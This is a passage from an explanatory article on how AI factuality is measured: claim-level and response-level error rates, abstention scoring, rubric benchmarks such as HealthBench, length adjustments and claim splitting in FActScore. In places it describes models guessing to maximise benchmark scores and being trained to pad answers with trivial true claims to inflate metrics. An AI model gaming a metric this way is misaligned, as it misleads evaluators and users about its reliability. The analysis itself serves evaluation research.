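| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 23% (on one reading) | 3% | any |

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.4 figures in March 2026. Two simple explanations could account for the response-level rate falling by only 18 percent when the claim-level rate fell by 33 percent.

GPT-5.4 may have written longer answers. If errors are rare, the response-level rate is roughly the claim-level rate times the number of claims per answer. The claim-level rate fell to 0.67 of its old value and the response-level rate to 0.82, so the number of claims per answer would have risen by about 22 percent (0.82/0.67 ≈ 1.22).

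The other explanation, saturation, applies even if answer length stays the same. When answers often contain more than one error, removing a third of the errors leaves many answers with at least one. If false claims are independent and each answer makes many claims, the share of answers with an error is close to 1 − exp(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of false claims per answer. If *m* were 1.5 for the older model, 78 percent of its answers would contain an error. Cutting false claims by 33 percent would lower *m* to about 1.0 and the share of answers with an error to 63 percent, a relative reduction of 18 percent.

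An average of 1.5 false claims per answer is plausible for prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had failed on them. We can't tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right, or whether both contributed. If answers stayed the same length, those that still had errors contained about 18 percent fewer false claims on average. That helps a user who finds and corrects mistakes, but not one whose appeal has already failed because of one wrong deadline.

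OpenAI says GPT-5.5's two improvements differ in size because the model makes more claims per response, but the wording of the claim-level figure is ambiguous. It says GPT-5.5's claims are 23 percent "more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, this means the share of correct claims is 1.23 times what it was for GPT-5.4, which is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at least 19 percent of its claims wrong. The GPT-5.4 announcement used "less likely to be false" for the same kind of comparison, so OpenAI may have meant that the error rate fell by 23 percent.

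If errors are rare, the second reading implies that the number of claims per answer rose by a factor of 0.97/0.77, or about 26 percent. If the older model averaged 1.5 false claims per answer, saturation would explain some of the difference, and an increase of about 21 percent in claims per answer would be enough. Saturation alone is an unlikely explanation because it would require nearly four false claims per answer, with 98 percent of GPT-5.4's answers containing an error.

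A 26 percent increase in claims and a 23 percent lower error rate would leave the number of false claims per answer almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 would give users more correct information, but its answers would be almost as likely as before to contain an error.

The two rates sometimes change by similar amounts. For the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI summarized both with a single figure, a reduction of roughly 60 percent. If both rates fell by about that much, the simplest explanation is that errors were too rare for saturation to matter and the new answers made about as many claims as the old ones.

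### Testing models on errors that users reported

In 2026 OpenAI also began to report whether a new model repeats a particular mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes the procedure. OpenAI gives the new model conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and records two things:

- whether the answer contains any factual error, which is the response-level error rate
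- whether the answer repeats the specific error that the user flagged

Suppose a user reported that a chatbot gave the wrong closing date for a grant. A new model that gives the right date but invents an application fee would fail a test that scores the whole response but pass one that checks only the date.

GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on the first measure and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, with the largest gains when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI continued to test models on user-flagged cases in two October 2026 cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

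The second measure is attractive because it is based on errors that real users noticed and cared enough to report. It also does not depend on how many claims an answer makes or how a grader divides them, so a model cannot improve its result by adding easy, true statements around a mistake.

But the way OpenAI selects these conversations limits what we can conclude from the results. OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use. The set also contains only errors that users noticed. Someone who believes an incorrect dose has no reason to flag it, so the test may miss the errors people are most likely to act on.

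Selection can also favour newer models. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different questions. If the flagged conversations come from users of the first model, the set will contain many questions that it gets wrong, and the second will look better. The second model's advantage is likely to be greatest on the repeated-error measure, since the first model made those exact mistakes. Using flagged conversations from several earlier models would reduce this bias, but the set would still contain none of the new model's own reported failures.

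### Published rates with no stated unit

Readers need to know the unit and the severity threshold to interpret an error rate, but developers do not always report them. A table in OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark" without giving the unit.

If a model makes errors in 4.2 percent of its claims and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 35 percent of its answers contain an error. If 4.2 percent is instead the share of answers with an error, the claim-level error rate is about 0.4 percent under the same assumption, and users would encounter errors far less often.

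Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the figures also changed after publication. On launch day they fell to 2 percent for Astra and 9.4 percent for Sol, and OpenAI later restored the original values. The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and the test setup. A variation of that size is about as large as a rate of 4.2 percent.

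Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. The fewer the items, the further chance could move the result. If the 4.2 percent rate is a share of answers, its margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.8 percentage points with 500 answers and about 0.6 with 5,000.

In its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI reports that 6.1 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors when it could search the web, down from 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI describes this as a 30 percent reduction. Without search, the share fell only from 12.7 to 12.0 percent. These figures don't show how severe the errors were.

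OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether minor errors count. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, counts answers with at least one major error and describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than earlier models. A change of 2.7 percentage points can be both a 30 percent reduction and a slight improvement, but the two documents may not count the same errors.

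### Objections to response-level scores

Critics object that the measure penalizes long answers. If a model gets 2 percent of its claims wrong and makes 20 independent claims per answer, 33 percent of its answers contain an error. If the developer trains it to stop after ten claims, this falls to 18 percent, although each claim is just as likely to be wrong as before and users learn half as much.

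Supporters accept the arithmetic but argue that it reflects a real risk, since a person who relies on all 20 claims is more likely to rely on a false one. They can also check whether length explains a result by reporting the number of correct claims, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. If gpt-5-thinking had kept its error rate but made as many claims per answer as o3, the formula predicts that 33 percent of its answers would contain an error instead of 29 percent. The formula predicts 70 percent for o3, so brevity explains little of the difference between the models.

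An evaluator could also adjust the score for length. OpenAI does this on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians where longer answers tend to score higher. According to OpenAI, a response loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Similarly, an evaluator measuring response-level error rates could estimate how the chance of an error rises with length and compare models at the same length.

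The boundary of a response is also somewhat arbitrary. At a claim-level error rate of 2 percent, a single answer with 30 claims has a 45 percent chance of containing an error. If a model splits the same 30 claims evenly across three replies, each reply has an 18 percent chance, so the model's response-level score is much better. A user who reads all three replies still has a 45 percent chance of encountering an error. For long conversations, it may make more sense to count the conversations that contain an error than the replies that do.

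Response-level scores also saturate when models make many mistakes. If a model halves its claim-level error rate from 20 to 10 percent while writing 50-claim answers, more than 99 percent of the answers still contain an error. Min and colleagues made this point with their example of the two biographies that would both score zero.

As models improve, the response-level score becomes better than the claim-level score at showing how much further gains matter to readers. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports hallucination rates below 1 percent with browsing in five areas, including law, finance and current events. A further fall from 1 to 0.5 percent would look small on a chart of claim accuracy, but by the formula, the share of 50-claim answers with at least one error would drop from 39.5 to 22.2 percent.

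Long answers also magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose an answer makes 20 true claims and an LLM grader wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims. If those mistakes are independent, the answer has an 18 percent chance of failing. This is a practical concern, because people agreed with OpenAI's grader on only 75 percent of the claims they checked for GPT-5. Human reviewers can reduce the problem by rechecking the claims that the grader rejected, stopping once they confirm one real error in an answer. Finding errors that the grader missed is harder, because reviewers must also check the answers that passed.

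The most common objection to all-or-nothing scoring is that it treats a wrong date as seriously as a wrong drug dose. Evaluators usually respond by counting only major errors, as OpenAI did in its GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards. In its tests on user-flagged conversations, OpenAI counted errors of any severity, so those rates are not comparable with the major-error rates. Other evaluators weight errors by severity instead of using a threshold.

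A threshold keeps trivial mistakes from failing an answer, but it makes the score depend on a judgement about the user. The wrong launch year for a painkiller brand is harmless to someone with a cold, while a wrong date in advice about a parking fine can make someone lose their appeal. A grader that sorts errors only by type would treat both as wrong dates, so it also has to consider what the person was trying to do.

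## The case for scoring the task

Supporters of task-level scoring want a factuality test to start from the user's need for an answer or help with a decision. Before any model answers, the evaluator lists what a good answer must contain, and afterwards checks each answer against the list. With such a list, an evaluator would have noticed the missing warning in paracetamol answer C, which got full marks on the claim count.

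The simplest tests of this kind use questions with a single correct short answer, such as a name or a date. For longer answers, experts write a rubric, a list of things the answer should include and sometimes things it should not. In the most direct test, researchers give a person a problem and a chatbot, and record what the person decides. That takes participants and time, so the task-level scores that come with new models usually rely on short answers or rubrics.

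### SimpleQA and the choice of denominator

On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions in the GPT-5 system card, each answer is right, wrong or an abstention, so the grader doesn't have to split answers into claims. But an evaluator still has to choose the denominator for the error rate.

OpenAI reports hallucination rates of 26 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75 percent for o4-mini, although the two models have similar accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives their abstention rates as 52 and 1 percent. Each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100 percent, so the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, including those it declined in the total.

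Other evaluators divide by the questions a model attempted, or by the questions it did not answer correctly. The last two columns below apply those definitions to the figures OpenAI published for five models without web access.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
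| o3 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

OpenAI's hallucination rate is the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, which is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. By this measure, the tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano does better than gpt-5-thinking, 31 percent to 40. But it answers only a fifth as many questions correctly, and about three in four of the answers it gives are wrong. A user who already has an answer on the screen needs this second rate, the share of attempted questions answered wrongly. The last column shows how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, and o3 and o4-mini look worst there because they almost never decline.

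Abstention matters for training as well as for comparing models. OpenAI argues that models hallucinate partly because most tests count only right answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" gets zero, so over thousands of questions the guesser scores higher. OpenAI proposes deducting more for confident errors than for admitting uncertainty. It thinks adding a few tests scored this way won't be enough if the main ones continue to reward guessing.

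The deduction for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no deduction, any guess is worth making. With *k* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with *k* = 3, only if it is more than 75 percent sure. A nurse checking a dose would want a higher *k* than a quiz player would.

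### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a deduction of 1. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

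An LLM grader sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

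accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

This hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so a model can lead on accuracy and still have a high one. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36 percent, but its index score of 4.8 was the best of the 36 models and one of only three above zero.

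By September 2026, accuracy was much higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly, the most of any model so far, but had a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, answered 65.4 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63.6 percent. These figures imply that the new model answered 23.8 percent of all questions incorrectly and the old one 22.0 percent. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the index did not change.

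In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* again lists Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the best index, now called the net score. The page gives only some of the figures for each model in its summary, but the formulas supply the rest, marked here with "about":

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
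|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Per hundred questions, the Claude model gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Gemini. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer the Claude model, but anyone else would probably be better off with Gemini.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50 percent. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67 percent, although it still gives 20 wrong answers. Part of Fable 5.1's higher rate comes from this effect.

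A model with little knowledge can also have a very low hallucination rate. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that is not among the leaders for accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth in 2025. They point out that no model came close to this, since the most cautious one still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

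Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10 percent of the weight in the company's overall ranking of models and one minus the hallucination rate 5 percent. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn a third of the points available for this test.

### HealthBench

Few health questions have a one-word answer. OpenAI's HealthBench uses 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, some synthetic and others from people trying to find models' weaknesses. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, writing or research.

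The model writes the next reply in the conversation. An LLM grader then decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Criteria with negative points describe things a reply should not do, and reduce the score if the reply does them.

In an invented rubric for scoring the three paracetamol answers from the earlier example, a typical criterion might be "Warns against taking other medicines that contain paracetamol", worth 8 points.

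| Invented criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking other medicines that contain paracetamol | +8 | met | met | – |
| Gives a daily maximum of eight 500 mg tablets | +7 | met | – | met |
| Says that people under 50 kg may need a lower dose | +5 | – | – | – |
| Gives a daily maximum above 4,000 mg | −10 | – | met | – |
| **Score** | | 15/20 = 75% | −2/20 = −10% | 7/20 = 35% |

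The claim count ranked C first and did not distinguish A from B. This rubric ranks A first and the answer with the dangerous dose last. A's error about the brand's age doesn't affect its score because nobody needs that fact to take the tablets safely.

HealthBench's criteria cover factuality but also such things as communication and whether the reply followed instructions, so a model could gain points by explaining the same facts more clearly.

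### Adjusting for length

A longer answer has more chances to fail under response-level scoring but more chances to gain points under a rubric, because each extra sentence might meet another positive criterion. Padding doesn't lower a rubric score unless it meets a negative criterion. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without making them more useful, and begins to report scores adjusted for length.

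OpenAI estimated the size of the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to score against length. A reply of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for each additional 500 characters and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters, so its deduction is 2.99 × 2,222/500, or 13.3 points.

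| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | −3.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | −1.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | −1.9 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 goes from first to last. It led GPT-5 by only 1.1 points with replies that were 1,318 characters longer, so any deduction above about 0.4 points per 500 characters would move it out of first place. Its fall to last place depends much more on the exact deduction. GPT-5.1 falls behind GPT-5.4 only at about 2.2 points per 500 characters, and at half of OpenAI's rate it would have come third, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5.

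The adjustment also shrinks the apparent decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, from 4.7 points to 1.2. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5 with or without the adjustment, and the adjusted scores are 51.8 and 46.2. Long replies don't guarantee a good score on that benchmark. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest replies and scored lowest of the five models even before the adjustment.

A linear correction for length is crude. It deducts as much from a reply that uses the extra length for a necessary warning as from one that repeats itself. Taken literally, it would also give a one-word reply nearly 12 points on HealthBench. OpenAI estimated the effect of length from its own models, but Artificial Analysis applies the same deductions to every developer's models, which may gain more or less from longer replies.

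### Short questions and long answers

Critics object that performance on short questions is a poor guide to the long answers people usually get. Results in the GPT-5 card support this objection. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got only 13 percent fewer SimpleQA questions wrong than o3, but its claim-level error rate in biographies was 85 percent lower.

One likely reason is that the model can choose which facts to include in a long answer. If it is unsure when someone married, it can leave the marriage out of a biography, but a SimpleQA question requires one specific fact, so the model must guess or decline. Supporters of scoring the task reply that users often need a particular fact, and a biography that omits it doesn't help them.

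Short-answer tests also use unusually hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from several developers to make sure the questions were hard enough, and the company later removed those that had become too easy. The error rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

### Who writes the rubric

A rubric reflects the views of the people who wrote it. In the invented example, removing the negative criterion would raise answer B to 8/20, or 40 percent, and put it ahead of C. A rubric writer who forgot that criterion, or thought the missing points were penalty enough, would rank the answer that allows twelve tablets a day above one that states the correct limit.

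The choice of criteria and cases also affects published results. OpenAI reports two variants of HealthBench, Consensus and Hard. After length adjustment, the same five models score between 94 and 96 on Consensus and between 25 and 35 on Hard. GPT-5.4 is first on Consensus but fourth on Hard and on the main test.

Evaluators must also decide how to combine the criteria. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives credit only if the work meets every criterion, and a typical task has 55 of them. If a model had a 98 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 55 only 33 percent of the time. The same model would therefore score 98 percent by criterion and 33 percent by task. The reported results also include the number of tasks that missed only one or two criteria.

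Supporters answer that claim-level scoring also involves a choice of weights, since it counts every claim equally. A written rubric at least lets other experts see the weights and dispute them. They can do this with HealthBench, which OpenAI has published in full, but less easily with Harvey LAB-AA, because its tasks are private and outsiders can see only a few examples.

### Right conclusions from false statements

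Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because of a scuffed wall. A model correctly says no, but cites a law that doesn't exist. A test that checks only the conclusion gives this answer full marks, but the tenant may not learn that the citation is false until the landlord's lawyer points it out.

Rubric graders can miss such errors because they often don't see the evidence. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis gives the grader only the finished work, not the source files it cites. The grader must judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed, and must not fail an item because it can't check a source. An invented citation in the right format could therefore pass.

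The usual reply is to require accuracy as well. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA gives a task zero if the work submitted contains a material hallucination, however well it meets the rubric. Harvey had found that hallucinations were one of the main deciding factors when legal experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive pieces of work. To find hallucinations, one LLM lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another reviews each one and can dismiss it. But the check would miss the tenant's imaginary law, because it doesn't cover citations to statutes or court decisions.

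MLCR-AA, which tests models on long medical records, has a similar rule. An answer passes only if at least two of three LLM judges find it both complete and accurate. Accuracy covers everything the answer says about the patient's record, including details the question didn't ask for. A model that reaches the right conclusion about an injury but misstates the date of an earlier operation would fail.

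Rules like these make the result partly a response-level score, so a minor error can again fail a useful answer. The Harvey test deals with this by giving a zero only for material errors. Either way, a grader still has to identify the individual statements that might be false.

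## How splitting an answer into claims moves the score

Suppose a model makes five statements about visiting a museum. Four are true. The fifth says that the museum stays open until six from Thursday to Sunday, when in fact it closes at five. A grader could divide this answer into claims in several ways:

| How the grader splits the answer | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
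| Leaves all five statements whole | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Cuts the true statements into 19 claims and leaves the error whole | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Cuts the true statements into 16 claims and the error into one claim per day | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Leaves the true statements whole and cuts the error into one claim per day | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The answer is the same in every row, but its score ranges from 50 to 95 percent. The number of claims doesn't explain this, since the second and third rows both have 20. What matters is whether the grader cuts true and false text equally finely. Suppose an answer has *S* true and *F* false statements, and the grader turns each true one into *a* claims on average and each false one into *b*. Then:

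factual precision = *Sa* / (*Sa* + *Fb*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, splitting has no effect on the score. In the second row, *a* is 4.75 and *b* is 1, so splitting raises the score. In the last row, *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, so splitting lowers it.

Graders can split the same text into different claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences and produced different numbers of claims for 66 of them, with ChatGPT producing more for 48 and fewer for 18. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in scientific peer reviews, five extraction programs produced between 739 and 2,464 claims. Even a single grader can vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half of the responses got identical lists of claims.

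The instruction to make claims "atomic" leaves open how finely to split an answer, because most claims can be divided further. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) includes a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California. A grader could count the sentence as one claim, or as six: that he died, the month, the day, the year, the neighbourhood and the state. None of the splitting methods in the study separated the parts of the date or the place.

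### What raises the score

The easiest way to raise a claim-level score is to pad the answer. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score for factual precision. Padding can be less obvious, as in a biography of the footballer Adil Rami that says he is a professional player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. These count as three supported claims but give the reader only about one fact. Vague statements, such as that a famous person received recognition for their work, also raise the score because they are almost certain to be true.

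To measure how much padding could raise the score, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much older model with very little factual knowledge, to write bad biographies. They trained each model in two styles, one full of statements that would be true of almost anyone with a biography, and one that repeated the easiest facts. They then scored the results with FActScore, with and without their own filter, Core.

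| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 beat a normal Mistral by 28 points with answers that contained almost no information. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

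Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals. For example, if 18 of a biography's 30 claims are true, it scores 60 percent. Making nine of the true claims false lowers the score to 30 percent, but adding 23 trivial true claims brings it back to 60 percent (32 of 53).

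Most models are unlikely to write like this unless a developer rewards them for it. But researchers have already trained models to score well on metrics such as FActScore, and Jiang and colleagues warn that some of the gains could come from exploiting the metric.

A splitter can inflate the score of an answer that contains no padding. Another of Jiang and colleagues' examples is a sentence saying that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. A splitter might extract four claims from it:

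- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Michael Collins was a pilot.

The sentence now contributes four supported claims, so any error elsewhere in the answer lowers the score less. If the model had written 1968 instead, only the first claim would be false, and the sentence would score 75 percent.

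Splitting too little can raise scores as well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that checkers sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a checker might accept the claim that a museum opened in 1912 and owns 300 paintings based on a page that confirms only the opening date.

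### What lowers the score

Splitting can remove the context that a claim needs. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, give the example of an answer that says the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on several factors, including how it performs in combat. FActScore's splitter turns part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A search is unlikely to find support for that sentence, because the sentence names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects.

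Opinions lower the score if a grader treats them as facts. Suppose the museum answer also says that the café is a lovely place to end the afternoon. No reference work will confirm this, so a grader with only the labels "supported" and "not supported" will probably count it as an error.

A splitter can also copy one error into several claims. Suppose a biography says that Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867 to two teachers. The city is wrong, since she was born in Warsaw, but the rest is right. Compare two ways of splitting the sentence:

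| Separate details | Accumulated details |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Kraków (**false**) | Curie was born in Kraków (**false**) |
| Curie was born in 1867 (true) | Curie was born in Kraków in 1867 (**false**) |
| Curie's parents were teachers (true) | Curie was born in Kraków to two teachers (**false**) |
| **67%** | **0%** |

Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's splitter often accumulates details in this way, as do the examples in its prompt. The effect on the score depends on where the error is. Repetition raises the score for the Collins sentence, where a wrong date appears in only one of the four claims, but lowers it for the Curie sentence, where the wrong city appears in every claim.

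The splitter may also extract claims that the answer never made. One method that Wanner and colleagues tested turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The model that wrote the biography then loses points for the splitter's mistakes. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that a splitter could also change a false claim into a true one, which would hide the model's error.

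Language models rarely make such mistakes when they split answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 were hard to understand out of context. Fifteen answers are weak evidence about how splitters handle unusual text, but the result suggests that invented claims are now a smaller problem than uneven splitting.

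### Seven ways of splitting the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the splitter matters by varying it alone. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues released with FActScore, which cover 500 people and come from 12 language models. They split each biography in seven ways, then used the same checker and the same Wikipedia evidence each time.

Five of the methods prompt a language model with instructions and examples. The researchers based one of these, their own, on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of an atomic fact, so each claim gives a property of one thing or a relation between two. A sixth method also shows the language model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The seventh takes claims directly from such an analysis and uses a language model only to make them readable.

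| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | Alpaca 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 40.8% |
| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 54.9% | 41.1% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% | 40.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 35.1% |
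| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 38.9% |
| Grammatical analysis alone | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 30.0% |

The six methods that prompt a language model to split answers gave average scores within 2.3 points of each other. The method based on grammar alone gave an average score about nine points below the next lowest. Only 86 percent of its claims followed from the sentence they came from, compared with 94 to 98 percent for the others.

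Individual models' scores changed more than the averages did. The WiCE prompt and the Russell-inspired prompt both averaged 33.0 percent, although the second produced more than twice as many claims. But switching from the first to the second lowered GPT-4's score by 3.7 points and raised Alpaca 13B's by 3.8. GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 13B shrank from 19.7 points to 12.2, even though the answers were the same.

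The order of the models was more stable. Four of the seven splitters produced the same ranking of all 12 models. FActScore's prompt with fewer examples swapped two versions of Vicuna, and the WiCE prompt swapped two pairs of neighbours. The method based on grammar alone made the most important change, moving GPT-4 from first to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. About 94 percent of the claims it extracted from Alpaca 65B's biographies followed from the text, compared with only 83 percent for GPT-4's, and this difference in errors helps explain why Alpaca 65B overtook GPT-4.

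This suggests that a reasonable splitter changes the level of the scores, the size of the gaps between models, and sometimes the ranking of models with close scores. The study covers only English biographies written by models from 2023 or earlier. Lage and Ostermann found a similar pattern when they replaced the language models in FActScore.

Recent work by Amatya and colleagues, which compared methods for making models more factual, found large effects from other parts of the grading process. When they rechecked biographies against the subject's own Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision for these long-answer methods by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second set of prompts, Alpaca-Fact.

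The largest change came from the rule for scoring answers in which the extractor finds no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero. On Alpaca-Fact, a model trained with a method called FAITH scored 10.1 percent under this rule, but 78.1 percent when they excluded such answers. If the score is an average over answers, this implies that the extractor found claims in only about 13 percent of the model's answers. Neither figure describes the model well by itself, because the first counts an answer with no claims the same as one whose claims are all false, and the second leaves out most of the model's answers.

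Other 2026 studies compare extractors but don't test whether they change the ranking of models. *Peerify* compares the extracted claims with a reference list. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether the claims follow from the text and make sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, shows why the effect of splitting is hard to isolate. The researchers reran their whole grading process with two other language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and compared the scores with those based on experts' labels. But the experts had labelled the original list of claims, and each new model produced a different list. Having experts label every list would have cost too much, so the researchers could not tell how much of any disagreement came from the splitting.

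### Does splitting make checking more accurate?

Splitting an answer into claims can change its score without making the score more or less accurate. To test whether splitting improves accuracy, researchers take texts that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. They run a checker on each whole text, then on its separate claims, and combine the results for the claims. They usually report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts the checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

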